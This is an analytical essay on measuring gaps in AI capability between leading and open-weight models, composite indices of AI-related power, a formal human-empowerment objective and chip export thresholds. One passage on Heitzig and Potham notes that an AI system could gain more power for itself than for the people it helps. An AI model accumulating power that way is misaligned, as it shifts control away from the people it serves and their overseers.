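METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do on their own, reports hours instead of points. It estimates how long skilled people take to do each of a set of software tasks, has a model attempt them, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which its chance of success is 50%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's estimate that the time horizon of the leading models doubles about every seven months.

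Hours have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one model's horizon is twice another's. But the gap in hours depends on the success rate METR chose. METR found that the horizon at a success rate of 80% is about a fifth as long as at 50%. Two models with horizons of ten and five hours at 50% would therefore have horizons of about two hours and one hour at 80%. The ratio would still be two, but the gap would fall from five hours to about one.

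### When a lead closes and when it lasts

Fogelson and colleagues show that whether a follower ever catches up can depend on the choice of metric. They imagine a leader that increases its spending on training exponentially and a follower with a fixed budget. Both benefit as chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so their *effective compute*, which counts these improvements as well as spending, grows exponentially for both, but faster for the leader.

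Suppose the leader and the follower both start with effective compute *C*₀, and each year the leader's is multiplied by *b* and the follower's by *a*. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that each year hardware improves by a factor of about 1.36 and methods by 2.8, and that the leader triples its spending. This makes *a* about 3.8 (1.36 × 2.8) and *b* about 11.4 (3 × *a*).

A metric *P* gives the performance that a developer gets from each amount of effective compute. Fogelson and colleagues consider metrics that change smoothly and never fall as compute rises. They call such a metric *meek* if, for every *b* > *a* > 1 and every *C*₀,

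*P*(*b*ᵗ*C*₀) − *P*(*a*ᵗ*C*₀) → 0 as *t* → ∞

The gap disappears in the long run no matter how much faster the leader grows, so "the meek inherit the earth". Any other metric of this sort is called *mighty*, and on it the gap may grow forever or settle at a fixed size.

The paper's first theorem is that every metric with an upper limit, such as a score from 0 to 100%, is meek. Performance never falls as compute grows and can't pass the limit, so it approaches some highest value. The follower's compute also grows without bound, so the follower approaches the same value, only later.

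For metrics without an upper limit, the boundary is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The logarithm of the leader's compute is *t* log *b* + log *C*₀, and the follower's is *t* log *a* + log *C*₀. The ratio of these two approaches log *b* / log *a*, which is 1.82 with the estimates above. Taking a second logarithm turns a fixed ratio into a fixed difference, so the gap in log log *C* settles at log 1.82, or 0.60. An unlimited metric is meek if and only if *P*(*C*) / log log *C* approaches zero, which means that it must grow more slowly than log log *C*. (The theorem also requires the rate at which *P* rises with log log *C* to end up moving in only one direction.)

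With natural logarithms, some examples are:

| Metric | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|
| √(log log *C*) | Closes |
| log log *C* | Settles at 0.60 |
| log *C* | Grows by 1.1 every year |
| √*C* | Grows exponentially |

Few quantities grow as slowly as log log *C*, which rises by only about 1% when *C* goes from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. So in practice, when a metric is meek, it is usually because it has an upper limit.

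Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that the capability scale behind the ECI rises in line with log *C*, which would make it mighty. The Artificial Analysis index can't exceed 100, so it is meek. If the two developers kept going, the leader's advantage would grow forever on the ECI and shrink to nothing on any one version of the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis adds harder tests when models master the old ones, which can reopen the gap.

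Measuring the gap as a lag in time gives yet another result. After *t* years, the follower has the compute that the leader had after about 0.55*t* years. On any metric that keeps rising with compute, the follower is therefore about 0.45*t* years behind, and the lag grows by more than five months every year, even on a meek metric where the gap in scores has almost vanished.

These results are about the long run, and Fogelson and colleagues state their assumptions. If the leader's spending stopped growing exponentially but its compute still grew as a higher power of time than the follower's, the same metrics would be meek, though the gap would take longer to close. The follower also has to benefit from improved methods. If the leading companies kept most of their discoveries secret, the follower would catch up more slowly, but it would still catch up on meek metrics as long as some shared progress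 continued.

### One set of error rates, two gaps

A task that requires many correct steps shows how one improvement can produce both verdicts. Suppose a model makes an error on each step with probability *ε*, that the errors are independent, and that one error ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, and the longest task that the model completes at least half the time has about log 0.5 / log(1 − *ε*) steps. Now let both developers reduce their error rates to a tenth:

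| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Error per step, leader | 1% | 0.1% |
| Error per step, follower | 2% | 0.2% |
| Success on ten-step tasks, leader | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| Success on ten-step tasks, follower | 81.7% | 98.0% |
| **Gap in success (percentage points)** | **8.7** | **1.0** |
| Longest task done half the time, leader | 69 steps | 693 steps |
| Longest task done half the time, follower | 34 steps | 346 steps |
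| **Gap in length (steps)** | **35** | **347** |

The follower has nearly caught up with the leader on ten-step tasks, but the difference in the length of task they can manage has grown tenfold. The ratio of the two lengths has stayed at about two, so by that measure the gap has not changed.

The success rate on 1,000-step tasks also has an upper limit, but here the gap between the two developers grows. Both almost always fail at first, and later they succeed 37% and 14% of the time, a gap of 23 points. This gap would close only after further improvement. Fogelson and colleagues point out that gaps on meek metrics first rise and then fall, which can take years. Under their formulas, the leader's success rate on tasks that take a person an hour would be about 32 percentage points above that of a fixed-budget developer in early 2026, 12 points above it in 2030 and 1 point above it in 2035.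 The gap in time horizon would meanwhile grow from about 3 hours in 2026 to 390 hours in 2030.

The example assumes that both developers improve at the same rate, which somewhat favors the follower. Fogelson and colleagues cite an estimate that halving the error takes about 90 times as much effective compute. At the growth rates above, this would take the leader a little under two years and the follower more than three. The formula also greatly underestimates the length of the tasks a model can complete if it notices and corrects its mistakes.

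Which gap matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues describe an engineer who checks an AI model's code every few hours and wants it to be right, and another who wants to leave the model alone for as long as possible. The first will eventually be satisfied with almost any model, while the second will keep paying for the best one. Chess already illustrates both cases. Chess programs continue to improve against each other, but a program on any cheap phone can now beat a world champion.

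### How far behind open-weight and Chinese models are

Closed models led open-weight models by 3 points on the Artificial Analysis index in a report from September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The lead averaged 8 points on the ECI from January to May and was 31 points on the Progress Index in early December. The three indices use different units, so these figures don't contradict each other and can't show a trend.

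Analysts therefore often report the lag in months. They find the date when a closed model first matched today's best open-weight model. This needs only an ordinal scale, because rescaling the scores doesn't change the date as long as their order stays the same. But a four-month lag means a larger gap in capability when models improve quickly. The blogger thezvi makes this point in *On Kimi K3*, about a Chinese open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and guessed that the model was about six months behind.

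The lag also depends on how an analyst treats uncertainty. Epoch AI re-estimates its index many times on random samples of the test results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of these samples. By this rule, open-weight models were four months behind on average from January to May 2026. If Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score in its main estimate, the lag would be six months. Under the 5% rule, worse data can also make followers look closer, because a weaker model scores higher in more of the samples when the scores are less certain.

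Raschka uses the Progress Index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the best closed model on 3 December 2026 was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points, and the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days before that date. When Kimi K3.1 Pro was released, the lag was only 64 days. It grew by 29 days because no better open-weight model came out in the meantime, so the date an analyst picks can change the measured lag by a month.

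Government testers have looked at particular fields. The UK's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, compared GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with earlier American models. It matched one from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds later figures for cybersecurity and for a test of reasoning about photos of half-built furniture:

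| What the tests cover | Who measured it | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Epoch AI | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| General capability | Raschka, in HeadTopics | 3 months |
| General capability | CAISI | 6 months |
| Time horizon | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity | CAISI | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
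| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | 7 months |

Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general capability, while CAISI's suggest the opposite. The tests and dates differ, so it's too early to say which is right. CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2 as significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

All of these estimates may be too low, partly because developers can train their models to do well on tests that anyone can read. *How far behind are open models?* compared eight private tests with nine public ones and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on the private tests but only 4 to 6 on the public ones. The indices also leave out unreleased models, which include some of the leading American developers' strongest.

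The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones American, so the gap between open and closed models is also a rough estimate of China's lag behind the United States. But the two gaps can differ. In Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 175 days behind the closed models when it was released, compared with 64 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. China therefore leads in open-weight models while trailing overall.

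Individual tests don't always favour American models either. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published. A ranking by dominance would place neither model above the other. But Moonshot chose those tests, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that independent testers found Kimi K3 far behind in cybersecurity and mathematics.

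The small lags also show that open-weight developers have increased their budgets, learned from the leaders' models, or both, unlike the fixed-budget followers that Fogelson and colleagues model. By their formulas, a developer that matched the leaders in March 2023 and never raised its spending would now be about 20 months behind.

Forecasts of the gap are much weaker evidence than measurements of it. Mozilla estimated that the time horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would take the lead in about 11 months. Mozilla supports open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy. Epoch AI, however, found that open-weight models lagged slightly further behind in early 2026 than in the years before.

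### Rewards for being first

A small gap in capability can still produce a large gap in rewards. Suppose a government gives a contract to the model that does best on ten-step tasks. With the later error rates in the example, the two developers succeed 99% and 98% of the time, but the first gets the entire contract. Fogelson and colleagues call such rewards *positional* and accept that their theorems don't cover them, because each developer's reward depends on how well the others do. Even on a meek metric, the leader stays slightly ahead at every date, so it could win every contract while its advantage shrinks towards zero.

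In reality the winner depends partly on luck. If the government tried both models on 100 ten-step tasks, the leader would score higher about 60% of the time and tie or lose the rest of the time. With 1,000 tasks, the leader would win about 96% of the time. A more accurate test would therefore concentrate more of the contracts with the leader, even though neither model had improved.

Cybersecurity has both kinds of reward. Whoever finds a flaw first can repair or exploit it before anyone else knows about it, so a lead of a few months could be very valuable. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox.

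But an attacker can also wait for the fix. Mozilla's programmers publish fixes before users receive them, and Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn such fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The attacker only has to strike before users get the update, so it matters little that a better model exists. Fogelson and colleagues expect developers with small budgets to gain dangerous abilities of this kind, which make most of the harm possible once a model is good enough. If so, export controls on chips would delay a rival but not stop it.

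### Who holds the power a model confers

A capability score measures what a model can do. To learn anything about power from it, an analyst also has to know who can use the model and who can prevent others from using it.

The developer of a closed model can decide how much of its capability each customer gets. In 2026, Anthropic released two versions of nearly the same model. According to Understanding AI, selected organisations got Claude Mythos 5, which has few restrictions, while the public got Claude Fable 5, which passes dangerous requests to a weaker model. Two customers could therefore use almost the same technology but differ greatly in their power to find software flaws. OpenAI similarly limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers.

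A government can overrule both the developer and the customer. Financial Express' *Claude Fable FOMO?* reports that American export restrictions made Fable 5 unavailable in India. Anthropic had the model and Indian companies were willing to pay for it, but the American government decided whether they could use it. The threat of losing access can give that government power over the Indian companies.

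The strength of that threat depends on the next best model the user could switch to. Once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't change it or shut it down, as The Decoder points out. The lag between open-weight and closed models is therefore a rough measure of what a company or government can take away by cutting off access. If the lag is four months, the user loses about four months of progress and bears the cost of switching. A two-year lag would make the threat much more serious.

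This works only for users who can run the open-weight model. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory and at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The best open-weight model that could run on a single server was 10 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best for a single chip was 23 points behind. A user without a data centre must either use a much weaker model or rent computers from a cloud company, which can also end the contract.

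Users seem willing to switch. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that OpenRouter customers used top American and Chinese models about equally in May 2026. In June, use of the American models rose by two thirds and use of the Chinese ones tripled, which would give the Chinese models about 64% of the combined total. The newspaper attributes part of the demand for Chinese models to Washington's unpredictable decisions about access, and price probably explains a large part too. An average task in Artificial Analysis' tests cost $2.75 with Fable and $0.04 with DeepSeek's best model.

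Open-weight developers give up the power to exclude people, including those who want to do harm. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible", since nobody can recall a downloaded model. Two models with the same score can thus have opposite effects on concentration, because a better closed model gives its developer and that developer's government more to withhold, while a better open-weight model reduces what any other developer can threaten to take away.

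## Composite indices and formal definitions of AI-related power

Computing power, market shares and test scores each describe one thing an actor might use to gain power from AI. Some researchers have tried to describe the power itself. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index of how power is shifting between technology companies, governments, universities and civil society (the public and the groups that represent it).

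They want to measure power over others, which they regard as a relationship between two actors. They therefore call it "futile" to look for a single number that measures, say, a company's total power over everyone else, and Baldwin would have agreed.

### One company and one government

Kim and colleagues would describe A's power over B with six entries. Four come from Dahl: the bases, the means, the scope and the degree (the change in probability, which Dahl called the amount). The other two are the costs to each side. The example below uses invented probabilities to show how the entries might look for a technology company and a government considering a law on safety testing.

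| | Company over government | Government over company |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Money, AI expertise | Authority to make laws, a large budget |
| Means | Lobbying, advice on drafts | The testing law |
| Scope | Whether the law passes | Whether the company tests its models |
| Degree | Chance of passing falls from 0.7 to 0.5 | Chance of testing rises from 0.4 to 0.95 |
| Cost to the influencer | Lobbyists' fees | Inspectors' salaries |
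| Cost to the other side | Public anger if it drops the law | Delays if it complies, fines if it refuses |

The government changes the company's behaviour by 0.55 and the company changes the government's by 0.2. The difference of 0.35 does not measure the government's lead, because the two figures refer to different behaviour and one affects the other. Without lobbying, the chance of testing is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4, or about 0.79. With lobbying, it is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.4, or about 0.68. The company can therefore avoid some of the government's power by acting before the law exists, which two separate lists would not show.

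The last row also needs a clearer definition. Kim and colleagues describe the cost to B as the cost of complying in one place and the cost of refusing in another. Heavy fines for refusing make a company easier to influence, while heavy losses from complying make it harder.

Another choice is who counts as an actor. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) maps five kinds of power and treats AI as an actor alongside the state, enterprises and people. Kim and colleagues instead attribute power to the groups that shape AI systems. If a chatbot changes how people vote, the first approach could attribute the influence to AI and the second to its developer. The second seems better for questions about accountability, at least while a developer can change what its system does.

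### Whether the index could have a headline figure

Kim and colleagues admire the HHI and the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, because each turns something complicated into one number that people can follow. They write that the goal is not to reduce their own index to zero, which makes sense only if the index is a number. Yet they accept that the dimensions of power may not be commensurate, or comparable in a common unit.

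Kim and colleagues plan to publish a profile of each actor, a set of figures for each pair of actors and a written report, none of which requires a grand total. A total would need weights for money against legal authority, and for influence over laws against influence over testing. The Human Development Index has weights too, so they could choose some and persuade people to accept them, but the result would be the kind of single measure that they call futile.

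Ranking by dominance would support a more modest conclusion, such as that the company's power over the government had grown, only if no entry had moved in the opposite direction.

Kim and colleagues already conclude that technology companies are gaining power over the other groups, citing falling hardware costs, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. All three are changes in the bases of power, and two of them could also help universities and governments. Cheaper chips let a university do research that only a company could afford before. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests on the sort of resource counts that the index is meant to improve on.

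The index still appears to have no published scores. A 2008 handbook on composite indicators from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre sets out ten steps for building one. The first is a theoretical framework, which Kim and colleagues have completed. Later steps include choosing data, filling gaps, weighting, and testing how much the results depend on earlier choices.

For the remaining choices they recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own until the answers stop changing. Anonymity should help people from small organisations disagree with famous companies and professors. But stable answers show only that this panel has stopped changing its mind, and a different panel might reach different answers.

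The number of entries experts would have to judge could also be a problem. Four groups have 12 relationships, counting each direction separately, and six entries for each make 72. Kim and colleagues suggest that the technology sector could be split into ten actors. That would make 13 actors, 156 relationships and 936 entries, even if each scope contained only one kind of behaviour. Large panels are feasible, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts, but few experts could judge 936 entries well.

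A related index has progressed further because it is less demanding. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) reports pilot results for the AI Pluralism Index, which scores AI providers on participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. The index is meant to show how far the people whom AI affects can shape it, which is a question about power. However, a provider could consult widely and then ignore what it heard.

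### A ranking with one score for each country

Measures for countries tend to rely on resources, as Clancy and Naugle's does. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool covers much more and publishes a single score. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, define vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI in a country. They don't call this power, but Stanford's article about the results is titled *Global AI Power Rankings*.

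The 2024 edition has 42 indicators for 36 countries. It first puts each indicator on a scale from 0 for the lowest country to 100 for the highest:

Score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

It then takes a weighted average of the indicators in each of eight groups, called pillars, and a weighted average of the pillars:

| Pillar | Weight | Share of the total (%) | Some of its indicators |
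|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 10 | 28.6 | Publications, patents, notable models |
| Economy | 8 | 22.9 | Private investment, hiring |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 17.1 | Supercomputers, internet speed |
| Policy and governance | 4 | 11.4 | AI laws, a national AI strategy |
| Responsible AI | 2 | 5.7 | Conference papers on the subject |
| Education | 2 | 5.7 | Study programmes in English |
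| Public opinion | 2 | 5.7 | Social media posts and their tone |
| Diversity | 1 | 2.9 | Gender balance among AI workers |

Multiplying the two sets of weights gives the most that each indicator can add to a country's score. Internet speed and the number of notable AI models can each add 3.7 points, and private investment can add 3.6. Having a national AI strategy, a yes-or-no indicator, adds 4.4 points as long as some countries have one and others don't. In 2023 private AI investment was $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China. That gap was worth a little over 3 points, less than the 4.4 points for having a strategy.

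Four senior members of the Stanford team each chose a set of weights, and the tool uses the medians. These weights reflect both importance and data quality. The team considered education relatively important but gave it a 2 because the data covered some countries much better than others. The team also gave public opinion a 2, but because it considered the subject less relevant. Reducing the weight of poor data is sensible, but it means readers can't tell from a weight how important the team considers a subject.

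The zero point is also a convention. Suppose three countries have 20, 30 and 60 supercomputers, and the scale gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100. They score 0, 25 and 100, so the leader has four times the second country's score. If a country with no supercomputers is added, the other three score 33, 50 and 100, and the leader has only twice the second country's score. The ratio between the American total of 70.06 and China's 40.17, which Fattorini and colleagues describe as nearly double, therefore depends partly on which countries are at the bottom of each list.

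### How far the ranks move

The tool lets users change every weight with a slider, and some ranks can withstand much larger changes than others. Each pillar score runs from 0 to 100, so moving 1% of the total weight from one pillar to another changes the gap between two countries by at most 2 points. Overturning the American lead of 29.9 points over China would therefore require moving at least 15% of the weight. Moving less than 1% could erase the United Kingdom's lead of 1.7 points over fourth-placed India, if the two countries differed enough on the pillars involved.

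Fattorini and colleagues give a similar warning, because only about 9 points separate third place from tenth. They also publish three narrower indices, each in effect setting many weights to zero. The United States comes first on all three, but the countries behind it change. Luxembourg is less than a point behind China on economic competitiveness, and the United Kingdom and Belgium come second and third on policy and public engagement.

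Dividing by population moves Luxembourg into first place with 46.8, followed by Singapore with 43.7 and the United States with 27.3. A citizen might reasonably care about AI activity per person, but Luxembourg's rank isn't evidence that it could get the United States or China to do what it wants.

Editions are also difficult to compare. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data through 2024 and shortened the list of indicators, from 42 to 23 according to AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*. LatestLY's *Global AI Race* gives the new scores as 78.6 for the United States, 36.95 for China and 21.59 for India. India rose from fourth place to third while its score fell by 4 points, and the American lead over China grew from 30 points to 42. Some of this may be real, but these figures can't show how much because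 the indicators also changed.

### Power as the number of goals within reach

A mathematical definition can make such choices explicit. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, wanted an objective that would lead an AI system to preserve people's power. They define a person's power as, roughly, the number of different goals that the person could reach. This is "power to" do things, which someone alone on an island can have, and not power over others. Their formula is:

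*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^*ζ*

Here *V*(*g*) is the probability that the person reaches goal *g* if they try, allowing for mistakes, limited information and what other people and the AI system do. The measure is the logarithm of the sum, over all possible goals, of each probability raised to the power *ζ* (zeta). The result is in bits, and each extra bit represents twice as many options. A person who can reliably choose between 2 outcomes has 1 bit, and one who can reliably choose between 1,024 has 10.

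The parameter *ζ* sets how much reliability matters:

| Situation | Bits if *ζ* = 1 | Bits if *ζ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A choice between two certain outcomes | 1 | 1 |
| A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all | 1 | 0 |
| No influence, and one certain outcome | 0 | 0 |
| No influence, and four equally likely outcomes | 0 | −2 |

With *ζ* = 2, which Heitzig and Potham prefer, a person with no influence has less power in an unpredictable world than in a predictable one. This is odd as a description of power, but it encourages an AI system to reduce uncertainty, as they intended.

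Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, revised the measure and derived much of it from axioms. One axiom is that power should increase when a person's chance of reaching an already likely goal rises and the chance of reaching a less likely one falls by the same amount. This requires *ζ* to be above 1. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) builds on the same formula but allows *ζ* = 1, so not all researchers who use the formula require the axiom.

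Another axiom makes every goal count equally. A choice among 1,024 ringtones therefore counts for 10 bits, while the choice of whether to leave an employer counts for 1 bit. Lukes and Haglund's point that power depends on the significance of the outcomes applies here too. An analyst could leave out trivial goals, but only by making a value judgement about which goals are trivial. Heitzig and Potham themselves warn that a convenient but inaccurate set of goals could lead to wishful thinking.

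### How much inequality counts

To combine people's power into one figure, the 2026 version uses:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξW*)

The sum covers everyone, and *ξ* (xi) sets the aversion to inequality. Suppose that in one society two people have 1 bit each, while in another, one person has no choice at all and the other has 10 bits:

| Power of the two people | *P* if *ξ* = ½ | *P* if *ξ* = 1 | *P* if *ξ* = 2 |
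|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit and 1 bit | −0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 bits and 10 bits | −0.04 | −0.001 | 0.00 |

The unequal society is better if *ξ* is 0.5 and worse if *ξ* is 1 or 2. The axioms fix the formula's form but only require *ξ* to be positive, so which society is better depends on a value judgement.

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose *ξ* = 1 to stop an AI system from taking away someone's last choice between two options. With that value, no gain for one other person can make up for the loss, but gains for two others can. If three people have 1 bit each, Σ 2^(−*W*) is 1.5. If one person loses that bit and the other two rise to 3 bits, the sum falls to 1.25, which counts as an improvement.

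Their later paper gives the general rule that gains for *k* other people who start with 1 bit each can never make up for the loss if *k* ≤ 2^*ξ* − 1. Protecting one person against gains for a million others would therefore require a *ξ* of about 20, and *P* would then depend almost entirely on whoever has the least power. Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it with the idea that everyone has some minimal rights. Other parameters set how much the future counts and how evenly power should be spread over time.

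*P* depends mostly on the least powerful people, whereas the HHI depends mostly on the largest holders. Adding a person with unlimited power leaves *P* unchanged, so *P* would register a takeover only once other people had lost options. That may be too late for someone who wants to prevent domination, although the HHI can also be high without anyone having lost an important choice.

The formula also leaves out much of what Kim and colleagues want to measure. Heitzig and Potham did not study people's ability to affect what others can achieve. They point out that an AI system could gain more power for itself than for the people it helps. Because *P* includes only humans, it could rise even as the balance of power shifted towards AI.

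The main test so far was very small. In all five training runs, a robot in a simulated grid learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of a person's way, without being told where the person wanted to go. Only one person was present, so the test could not show what the aversion to inequality does. To apply the measure to a real society, an analyst would need a model of what millions of people could achieve and how they would behave, which nobody has.

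### Definitions by threshold

For some purposes it may be enough to know whether concentration has passed a certain point. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) defines such a point. Under its definition, concentration is extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses it to "severely disempower a majority of people", and the situation becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

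This avoids some of the hardest problems, such as ranking the United States against China or calculating what share of all power a company holds. In clear cases, an analyst also doesn't need to decide how much economic power equals a given amount of military power. If one company controlled the army, the economy and the news everywhere, and nobody could remove it, the definition would apply however one weighted them.

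Less clear cases again require weights. Suppose AI makes most people richer but leaves them no say in how they are governed. To call this severe disempowerment, one has to judge how far income makes up for lost political rights. Stead and Hobbs allow for political, economic, military and epistemic power (control over what people know and believe), but they give no rule for cases where some of these grow and others shrink.

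The meaning of "majority" also depends on which population is counted. Stead and Hobbs are concerned with global disempowerment, and no country has a fifth of the world's people. A permanent dictatorship in one large country would therefore not meet their definition unless its power reached well beyond its borders. That may be right for a definition of extreme risk, but it could lead some readers to think that such a dictatorship would not be serious.

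Counting the people below a line, as with poverty, could make the test more precise. Suppose severe disempowerment means having less than 1 bit in Heitzig and Potham's measure, and 45 people out of 100 have 0.9 bits. If six more fall from 1 bit to 0.9, a majority is below the line. If the original 45 fall to zero instead, the count stays at 45, although they lose far more power than the six did. A count also can't measure gradual change. Stead and Hobbs call a recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot, but their definition doesn't measure how much closer it brought anyone to the threshold.

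Entrenchment is probably the hardest part to measure, because it is a claim about the future. Once people can confirm that a situation is irreversible, it is too late to prevent it. Stead and Hobbs describe several ways entrenchment could happen. For example, AI might replace the officers, officials and workers whom leaders have always needed and who could refuse to cooperate. An analyst could track how many people a government still needs to enforce its orders, or how long a country could manage without a particular AI supplier. For the first part of their definition, Stead and Hobbs cite shares of chip sales and computing power. So people who use the threshold still need the partial measures to judge whether the world is approaching it.

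## What happens when governments and companies act on a measure

Guzzini claims that accepted measures change politics, which can happen in several ways. If a rule contains a threshold, people may redesign their products to stay on whichever side of it suits them, as navies did with 10,000-ton cruisers. They may also work on whatever gets counted and neglect the rest, or cite a ranking to justify a policy. There are examples of each in AI, though we can learn much more about power from some than from others.

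### Chips designed to fit a rule

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department agency that wrote the rule, wanted to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons design, military planning and surveillance. But it thought China's merging of civilian and military research made it hard to tell what an item was for, so the rule set limits on technical properties that engineers can measure.

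A chip needed a licence if it reached two limits at once. The first was a link speed (the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips) of 600 gigabytes per second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The second was 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to eeNews Europe. Regulators multiply the trillions of operations per second by the number of bits, which gives 600 × 8 = 4,800, and now call the result *total processing performance* (TPP).

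Nvidia responded by slowing the links. Its A800 was an A100 with a link speed of 400 instead of 600. A spokesperson told Reuters (via The Express Tribune) that the chip met the government's "clear test". Data Center Dynamics reported that Nvidia then cut the H100's link speed by about half to make the H800.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Under the 2022 limits | Under the 2023 limits |
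|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,832 | about half the H100's | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed |

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped link speed from the test and added *performance density*, a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The second condition was aimed at buyers who might combine many smaller chips. The bureau said in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that the density limit was meant to "preempt future workarounds". Exporters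 also had to notify the government about some weaker chips, including those with a TPP of 2,400 and a density of 1.6.

About three weeks later, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported that Nvidia had three new chips for China. The most important was the H20, a cut-down H100. Its TPP of 2,368 was 1.3% below the notification line. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives its density as 2.9, below the 3.2 at which a chip with that TPP would have needed a notification. Since link speed no longer counted, Nvidia restored it to the full 900 gigabytes per second.

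The H20 performs only 15% as many operations per second as an H100. But Patel and colleagues found that one of the new chips was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. The speed of generating text usually depends less on operations per second than on how fast a chip can read its memory, which neither rule limited. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) estimates that 1.46 million H20s were in place by the end of 2025. Its figures imply that these chips had about 2% of the processing speed of all Nvidia chips of the latest two generations, but 12% to 14% of the memory bandwidth. An analyst who counted only operations would have greatly underestimated how much the H20s added to China's capacity to serve users.

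The American decision to restrict chips would have lowered China's share of compute under almost any definition, so most of the effect came from the policy. But the choice of measure also affected who held an important resource. For seven or eight months in 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, which performs as many operations as an H100. Tom's Hardware reports that they trained models on it without significant problems, and DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model. If the 2022 rule had limited total processing performance (TPP) alone, it would have blocked those sales.

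It's less clear that it gave the United States more power over the Chinese government. By late 2025 the H20 needed a licence, and Washington had approved limited quantities. Chinese regulators then banned imports of the chip, apparently to help domestic suppliers. Because China was prepared to refuse the chip, a threat to withhold it would work poorly.

### From selling chips to renting them

In January 2026, officials seem to have set export limits to fit existing chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. AMD's published speed for the MI325X gives a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. The new test also covers memory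 bandwidth, which had made the H20 so useful.

The rule caps shipments of each product to China at half of what American customers receive. China can therefore get at most a third of the two countries' combined purchases of that product. But the rule doesn't limit China's share of compute, because American companies can also buy newer chips that China can't.

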